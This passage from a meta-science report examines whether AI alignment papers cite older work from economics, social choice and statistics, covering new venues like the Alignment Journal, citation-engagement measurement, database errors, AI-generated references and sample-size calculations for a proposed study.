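Some alignment researchers have created a new venue instead. ILIAD is a conference series for mathematical and conceptual alignment research, first held in Berkeley in 2024 with about 120 participants. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) write in *Proceedings of ILIAD* that they wanted a publication to bridge the gap between academia and the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers post alignment work. They acknowledge that some academics see alignment research as "often re-inventing the wheel" and neglecting prior literature, and they find substantial truth in many of the criticisms each side makes of the other.

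The first issue contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months. The organizers randomly assigned two reviews to each person who had submitted a paper, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise, which Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel list among the problems. Random assignment also does little to fill gaps in what papers cite, because the reviewers are all people who submitted. If none of them knows control theory, no reviewer will notice a missing control theory citation.

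For the second issue, the organizers introduced *reviewer abstracts*. One reviewer of each accepted paper writes a short public guide to it, which should cover its weaknesses and its relationship to earlier work. The organizers of the Alignment Journal, a successor to the proceedings, have published three examples. In one, the reviewer of a paper by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson about random neural networks calls the main result "a fairly straightforward extension of known results" but still useful. Readers outside the subfield lack this kind of information, and authors have an incentive to leave it vague.

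All three example abstracts relate their papers to earlier alignment or machine learning research, and none mentions older work in economics, statistics or control theory. One of the papers is about decision theory, and another is about how AI abilities grow with model size. The organizers chose the examples to show the format at its best, so they aren't representative. They do suggest that reviewers who are asked to discuss prior work will mostly discuss work they already know.

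### The Alignment Journal

The organizers of the journal announced in 2026 are trying to fix this by choosing different reviewers. They preferred a journal to a conference partly because they want reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, and conferences can draw reviewers from the people who submit papers. They also plan to announce submissions publicly and let any researcher volunteer to review one. An economist could volunteer this way, but the places the organizers mention for announcements, such as the Alignment Forum and the journal's own website, mainly reach people who already follow alignment.

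The expected pay is roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. Under one possible schedule, an excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early and with a reviewer abstract, would earn $1,500. That could cover the time a proper literature search takes. But the schedule also adds $100 for each week a review is early, and a reviewer in a hurry is more likely to skip the search.

The journal's acceptance rules may matter more than the fees. According to its statement of scope, the Alignment Journal doesn't require strict novelty and welcomes insightful work that translates or synthesizes existing results. Authors therefore have less reason to play down earlier research. For example, someone who showed that a known theorem from voting theory solves an alignment problem could say so in the title.

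The editors particularly welcome work that connects alignment with subjects such as mechanism design, social choice, and probability and statistics, but warn that a "token connection is insufficient". Their list, which they describe as open, includes dynamical systems but not control theory or evolutionary computation. For now they are unlikely to review papers on mathematical psychology, the field that produced some of the early models of choice that RLHF papers cite.

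Many of the journal's leaders appear earlier in this report. Hadfield-Menell is a senior editor, and Christiano, Conitzer and Irving are on the advisory board. Their involvement is a good sign that the journal will have expertise in economics and social choice. It will also make the journal's influence hard to measure, because these researchers were connecting the fields before the journal existed.

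As of its latest announcement, the journal was accepting submissions by invitation and planned to open to everyone in October 2026. Even if it opened on time, that would be too recent to have affected what the wider field cites. Larger venues are also inviting alignment papers. The AI conference AAAI, for example, issued a *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* (2025) for its 2026 meeting. A separate track won't broaden the papers' references, though, if alignment researchers do all the reviewing.

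### Why a rise would not identify its cause

Citations to social choice theory could rise sharply after a survey or workshop only because there are more safety papers. The main machine learning conferences accepted about seven times as many in 2025 as in 2023. If the same small percentage cited Arrow in both years, citations to Arrow would also rise about sevenfold. Comparing the share of papers that cite Arrow solves this basic problem, but not the others with attributing the rise to the survey or workshop.

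Growing interest in a topic can produce both a survey and more citations. Siththaranjan and colleagues published their Borda count result in the same month as the workshop that led to Conitzer and colleagues' survey, so the survey can't have prompted the result. By then RLHF was important enough that several people were starting to ask whose preferences it combined, so citations to voting theory would probably have risen without any survey.

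Who writes the papers may also change, as when social choice theorists begin writing about alignment. A workshop may have encouraged them to take up the subject, which would be a real effect, but a different one from teaching alignment researchers about voting theory. People who attend a workshop on social choice are likely to be interested in it already, so comparing them with people who didn't attend would make the workshop look more effective than it was.

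The survey by Conitzer and colleagues cites Moulin's 1980 article and Tideman's from 1987. A researcher could match these with social choice articles of similar age and fame that the survey omits, then compare how often safety papers cite each group. The figures below are invented.

| | Safety papers citing any, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works the survey names | 1% | 4% | +3 points |
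| Similar works it leaves out | 1% | 3% | +2 points |

The survey seems to have added one percentage point. The first row shows a rise of three points, but the second suggests that two of them would have come anyway. This estimate could be too high, because the survey's authors presumably picked the works most useful for alignment. It could also be too low, if readers who discovered the field through the survey went on to cite works that it doesn't mention. Leaving out papers by the survey's authors and the workshop's participants would help to separate the survey's effect on readers from its authors' citation habits.

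To test whether funding changes citations, researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly missed out. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, for example, has called for proposals from outside fields. An economist who wins a grant to work on alignment will almost certainly cite economics, so those references alone are weak evidence that the grant changed what anyone cites. Better evidence would be whether similar economists who just missed out wrote about alignment anyway, and whether alignment researchers who later cited the funded papers also began to cite economics. Comparing winners with near misses requires the list of rejected applicants, which only the funder has.

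Reviewers' influence should be the easiest to measure, because a paper's submitted and published versions have the same authors and topic. If a reviewer requested a reference and it appears only in the published version, it was probably added because of the review. The Alignment Journal requires authors to post each submission publicly as a preprint, so outsiders will be able to compare the two versions of every paper it publishes, as long as the original stays online. Checking each author's next paper would help show whether the change lasts, since someone who adds a reference to satisfy a reviewer may never cite that literature again.

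## What citation counts miss, and a study that could answer the question

A citation count doesn't distinguish papers that use earlier work from those that only mention it, for instance because a reviewer asked for the reference. In *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?*, Sudharsan, Leto and Pacheco (2026) tried to measure engagement, meaning how far a paper uses, tests or builds on a work it cites. They studied language-processing papers that deal with social science, on subjects such as propaganda and depression. Their figures don't describe AI safety papers, but their method is a good starting point for a study of that field.

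### How papers use the works they cite

Sudharsan and colleagues collected 2,031 papers published between 2014 and 2025. Five people read about 1,000 passages containing citations and sorted them into seven categories by the purpose of the citation. The table covers the 950 passages on which at least two readers agreed. Here, an outside work is one from any field other than computer science or linguistics.

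| Purpose | What the citing paper does with the work | Share of 413 citations to outside works | Share of 537 citations to other works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related work | Mentions it as similar research or as an example | 39% | 38% |
| Substantiation | Supports a claim with it | 24% | 16% |
| Use | Applies its method or tool almost unchanged | 13% | 21% |
| Analysis | Compares or criticizes it | 8% | 14% |
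| Substantiation and basis | Supports a claim with it, then builds on the claim | 6% | 3% |
| Definition | Takes the meaning of a term from it | 6% | 3% |
| Basis | Builds on its idea or method | 4% | 5% |

One paper, for example, cites evidence that people with depression use pronouns differently, so it keeps pronouns in its analysis of their posts. This citation counts as "substantiation and basis", the category Sudharsan and colleagues designed to capture deep use of another field.

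The readers often disagreed about a citation's purpose. Their agreement was 0.596 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It is often hard to tell whether an author is citing a work as evidence or just as an example.

Two researchers then rated 100 pairs, each a paper and one work it cites. They considered every mention of the work and scored from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the paper engages deeply with it. Agreement between the researchers was much higher, at 0.84. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because near misses count as partial agreement on the rating scale but not on the list of purposes.

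Sudharsan and colleagues used these ratings to fit a statistical model that predicts engagement from how often a paper cites the work for each purpose and in each section. They then used a language model to label the purposes of the remaining citations and predicted engagement for 34,956 pairs.

| Engagement level | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 22,398 | 64.1% |
| 2 | 9,328 | 26.7% |
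| 3 | 2,416 | 6.9% |
| 4 | 443 | 1.3% |
| 5 (highest) | 371 | 1.1% |

Only 814 pairs (2.3%) reached the top two levels, or about two for every five papers. These figures include works from the papers' own discipline, so shallow citation seems to be normal. If safety papers cited most economics in passing, that alone wouldn't show that they use economics less deeply than other work.

The predictions suggest that papers engage less deeply with outside works than with other works, in every year except 2014. The hand-labelled passages are less clear. Papers built on the cited work in 11% of citations to outside works and 8% of the others, counting both categories that include "basis". However, the readers drew their passages evenly from different sections of papers, so these percentages don't represent whole papers.

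The share of highly engaged citations is also sensitive to errors. The language model labelled 61% of test passages correctly, but it found only two of the ten that belonged under substantiation and basis. The engagement model predicted the exact level 56% of the time. If it wrongly moved 2% of the pairs from the two lowest levels to the two highest, about 635 of the 814 highly engaged cases it found would be false. It also tends to give higher scores to works that a paper mentions more often, so a theorem cited once, at the crucial step of a proof, could score too low.

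### Works that are missing from the list

This method starts from citations, so it can't detect the argumentation research that the 2018 debate paper left out. Only someone who knows the missing literature can notice that kind of omission.

Authors may also use an idea without citing its source. *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (Meng, Varol and Barabási, 2023) searched the full text of physics papers for phrases that clearly refer to a particular discovery. When a paper used such a phrase without citing the original work, the study counted a *hidden citation*. On average, the original papers had about as many hidden citations as ordinary ones, but the 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation had 8.8 hidden citations for every ordinary one.

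The chance that a paper naming a discovery would also cite the original fell by about 20% over 20 years, so citation counts probably understate the influence of older work the most. Authors often cited a newer paper instead. For most of the topics Meng and colleagues examined closely, around 60% of papers with hidden citations cited another paper that did cite the original.

Both patterns appear in AI safety papers, which sometimes state Goodhart's law without a source or cite a recent textbook for a much older theory. But a hidden citation may only repeat a slogan, and searching for hidden citations works only for ideas with distinctive names. A search for "Bradley–Terry" would find papers that use the model without citing the 1952 article, but no single phrase would find every paper that follows Holmström and Milgrom's advice to weaken some incentives.

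Counts of conference papers also leave out forum posts, where much safety research first appears. Posts often have links and footnotes instead of a reference list, so their citations are easy to miscount. Authors can edit a post years later, so a researcher would need an archived copy to know what it originally cited. Leaving posts out probably makes the field look better at citing older work than it is, since some of the complaints about redoing academic work are about posts.

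### Mistakes in the databases

OpenAlex, the open catalogue that several citation studies rely on, gives each work one main topic, which determines its field. This classification can go wrong. *OpenAlex* (2025), a guide to the catalogue's strengths and limits, describes an article on the regulation of animal cruelty in China that has no subject label mentioning law. An economics article about doctors' pay could similarly end up under medicine.

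According to *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall* (2024), the catalogue's software picks the right topic 53% of the time on average, and 72% when it has full information about a paper. Accuracy should be higher for fields, because there are only 26 of them compared with more than 4,500 topics, but the study found no published figure. The software also uses the works a paper cites to choose its topic, so a safety paper that cites a lot of economics is more likely to be labelled economics. A study that selected papers labelled computer science would then miss it.

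Errors can occur even earlier, when a program extracts the references from a PDF. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys of language models didn't match any digital object, and took this as a sign of widespread false references. A reader's question prompted a recheck against the surveys' source files. İlter (2026) explains in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* that the program had found no citations in 16 of the surveys and had often attached stray text to valid identifiers. The corrected count was 13 fabricated references out of 9,012, or 0.14%.

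A study of older references could make the same mistake without anyone noticing. Many old books and articles have no digital identifier, so a matching program may miss them more often than it misses recent papers, which would make reference lists look newer than they are.

### References chosen by AI

Some references may not reflect what the authors read, because they came from a language model. A reference to a work that doesn't exist is the clearest sign of this. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 contained one or more such references. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) identified nearly 300 papers with such references at six recent language-processing conferences, with a sharp increase in 2025.

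Fabricated references are too rare to change a field's averages much. Real works that a model suggested are a bigger problem for citation studies, because they look just like works the author found and read.

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the sentences containing citations from 1,746 language-processing papers published in 2025 and asked six AI models to write replacements citing the same number of real works. The models criticized or contrasted the cited work in 11% to 17% of sentences, compared with 19% for the human authors. When the models did so, they chose works that were on average 1.6 to 3.3 years older. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they considered only works old enough for the models to know.

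Authors who accept such suggestions could therefore make their reference lists older without reading anything old. But this would probably have little effect on the charge against AI safety. The works people cited for contrast averaged only 2.25 years old, so even the largest shift brings the average to about five and a half years, well short of ten. The models also tended to suggest famous papers, which in language processing are more likely to be about neural networks than voting theory.

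By contrast, *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which language models favoured more recent works. Those models generated reference lists, whereas Liu and colleagues' models filled gaps in an existing text, so the task may affect the result.

Chen, He and colleagues looked at published papers instead. Their November 2026 study, *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use*, followed 71,133 authors from many disciplines. The researchers scored each abstract by how closely its vocabulary resembled AI-written text, and used factors such as field and career length to predict how many of each author's abstracts would show signs of AI. They then compared authors who fell below the prediction in both 2023–2024 and 2025–2026 with authors who met or exceeded it in both periods.

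| | Mean reference age before 2023 | Mean reference age in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer signs of AI than predicted | 10.50 years | 10.60 years |
| As many signs as predicted, or more | 9.75 years | 9.01 years |
| Gap | 0.75 years | 1.59 years |

Almost half of the gap in 2025–2026 already existed before 2023, when few people could have been writing with AI. Researchers who studied only recent papers would have attributed the whole gap to AI. Authors with more signs of AI writing also cited a slightly wider range of subfields, about 0.7 more per paper in 2025–2026. As AI writing spreads, papers could therefore include more outside references and fewer older ones.

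Chen and colleagues measured the wording of abstracts, not how authors chose their references. An author could have found every source without AI and still used a chatbot to polish the abstract. Chen and colleagues suggest randomly giving some authors access to AI for comparable writing tasks and recording what they consult and cite. For existing papers, the best available check is probably to compare each author's recent papers with their earlier ones.

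### Measuring practice instead of citations

Researchers who report a t-test, a standard check on whether a difference could be due to chance, rarely cite William Gosset's 1908 paper on it. Looking for the tests is therefore a better way to find out whether AI researchers use statistics than looking for the references.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring what Matters* for benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare language models. They searched 46,114 conference papers and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark. Then 29 experts answered the same questions about each paper. Several questions were about whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure, an idea from psychological testing called *construct validity*. A test of reasoning has poor construct validity if a model can pass it by remembering the answers.

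The experts found some evidence of construct validity in 53.4% of the papers. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose one model answers 82 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 78. Without such an estimate or test, a reader can't tell whether the first model is better or the difference is due to chance.

These results are better evidence of the use of statistics than a count of statistics references could be. But they don't show where the researchers learned their methods, and only 8.1% of the benchmarks were about alignment. The experts also had trouble agreeing. On the 46 papers that two of them read independently, their average agreement was 0.524, again on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement.

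Researchers could do a similar study of safety papers, with questions suited to each outside field. For papers on training models with human feedback, they could check whether the authors say which rule they use to combine conflicting preferences. For papers on reward hacking, they could check whether the authors consider weakening the reward as well as improving it, and a paper could pass both checks without citing an economist.

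Small samples can seriously mislead in this kind of work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers for five practices. Four of the papers reported worst-case or adversarial results, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 16.8% to 68.7%. All four were about red-teaming or robustness, where adversarial testing is the subject of the research, so a different mix of topics would have given a very different total.

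None of the ten papers cited an independent check of its main claim, such as a replication or an outside audit. But the confidence interval for the share of papers that cite one extends to 27.8%, which would be fairly common, so this result doesn't justify Navaie's conclusion that such checks can't be common in alignment research. Replications also usually come after publication, so a new paper can rarely cite a replication of its own results.

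If a practice appears in none of *n* papers, the upper limit of Navaie's interval is about 3.84/(*n* + 3.84). That limit falls to 11% with 30 papers and 4% with 100. Navaie was the only coder for the ten papers, and describes them as a pilot for a study of at least 30 randomly selected papers with two coders. The plan for that study is public, which will make it harder to change the questions after seeing the results.

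### Designing the study

A study of how AI safety papers cite older work from other fields would need a rule for what counts as a safety paper, set before anyone looks at the references. The rule could use titles and abstracts but not citations, because selecting papers by what they cite would distort the result. It should include papers about a single application and stay the same for every year. Since the field's vocabulary changes, someone should also check by hand a sample of the papers the rule excludes from each year.

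The researchers would then match each safety paper with a non-safety paper from the same conference and year that uses similar methods. For example, they could pair a paper on training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests with one on training a chatbot to write better summaries. If both groups began citing more work from statistics, the cause would probably be a change across machine learning as a whole.

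Matching also helps account for the growing length of reference lists. Suppose each reference has a 0.5% chance of being a relevant outside work. A paper with 20 references then has a 9.5% chance of citing at least one, and a paper with 28 has a 13.1% chance. Longer lists could therefore raise the share of papers that cite outside work even if authors were no more interested in other fields. If the non-safety papers' lists had grown just as much, we could detect this effect by comparing the two groups.

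To detect omissions, the study would need a list of relevant older works for each topic. Specialists from the outside field and safety researchers could write these lists from a description of the problem, without seeing what any paper cites. They should be free to say that no older work is relevant, or the study would treat every paper as if it ought to cite older work. Having two panels work separately would show how much they disagree about relevance. A listed work should count only for papers published at least ten years after it, since a fixed cutoff year would create a false trend.

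Hindsight could bias the lists. A panel meeting in 2027 would probably think of Arrow and the Borda count partly because recent alignment papers have made them familiar. Starting from textbooks and handbooks published before those papers would reduce this problem.

Two coders would then read every passage that cites or names a listed work and decide whether the paper uses that work. They shouldn't know who wrote the passage, when, or whether it comes from a safety paper, so clues such as a mention of GPT-5, which would reveal a passage's rough date, would have to be edited out. A choice between "used" and "token" would probably be more reliable than a choice among seven purposes, because Sudharsan and colleagues' readers often disagreed about those. Coders should record separately when a paper cites a survey or textbook in place of the original.

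This last category matters most for testing the effect of bridging surveys. McMahan and McFarland (2021), in *Creative Destruction*, studied articles cited by invited reviews in Annual Reviews journals. Most of these articles were cited far less afterwards, because authors cited the review instead. A few that connected different parts of a topic received more attention.

A before-and-after count of citations to Moulin or Tideman could therefore make the 2024 social choice survey look useless or even harmful, even if its readers were using Moulin's and Tideman's ideas. This risk is smaller where safety papers rarely cited the older works before the survey, because there are few citations to lose. Still, the test should measure how often papers use the ideas, whichever source they cite, and compare that with how often they use similar ideas that the survey leaves out.

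### How many papers the study needs

Suppose 10% of safety papers in an early period cite at least one relevant outside work, and the true share later rises to 15%. The 10% is a guess because nobody has measured it. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and at most a 5% chance of reporting a change if there is none.

For two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ with an average of *p*, the formula in *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the number of papers needed in each period:

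*n* = [1.96 √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The number 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.842 from the 80% chance of success. With shares of 0.10 and 0.15, the average is 0.125 and the formula becomes

*n* = (1.96 × 0.468 + 0.842 × 0.466)² / 0.05² ≈ 686

The required number depends heavily on the size of the change.

| Change in the share of papers | Papers needed in each period |
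|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | about 200 |
| 5% to 10% | about 435 |
| 10% to 15% | about 686 |
| 10% to 12% | about 3,840 |

The main machine learning conferences accepted only 114 safety papers from 2019 to 2022. Comparing all 114 with the 1,743 from 2025 and 2026 would reliably detect only a rise of at least about eight to ten percentage points, depending on how the test estimates random variation. Adding more recent papers would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small early group. Adding the 101 papers from 2023 to that group would lower the threshold to about seven points with the formula above, but would make the contrast between early and recent years less clear.

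The researchers could enlarge the early group further by including preprints and workshop papers. They would have to include these in the recent group too, so that both groups cover the same kinds of publication.

Coding errors would increase the number of papers the study needs. If coders recognized 80% of the papers that cite a relevant work, and wrongly counted 5% of the others as citing one, a true rise from 10% to 15% would appear as a rise from 12.5% to 16.25%. Detecting it would take about 1,370 papers per period, twice as many as without coding errors.

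The comparison with non-safety papers adds uncertainty. If their share stayed at 10%, the study would need about 1,250 papers in each of the four groups to show that the share for safety papers had risen by five points. The formula also assumes that papers are independent, but many share authors who tend to cite the same works, so the study would need even more papers.

The simpler comparison would be manageable. With 686 papers in each period, two coders per paper and 20 minutes per reading, it would take about 915 hours. Coders could save much of that time by first searching the papers' source files for listed works, but they would still have to read some of the papers with no matches to estimate how many hidden citations the search had missed.

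Testing individual surveys would be harder, because each is relevant to only some safety papers. The economics of contracts, for instance, is probably most useful for research on multi-agent safety, and the same conferences accepted only 45 papers on that topic between 2019 and 2026. Even if the 2018 survey by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield changed what many of its readers cite, we couldn't tell from these papers, because they all came out after the survey.
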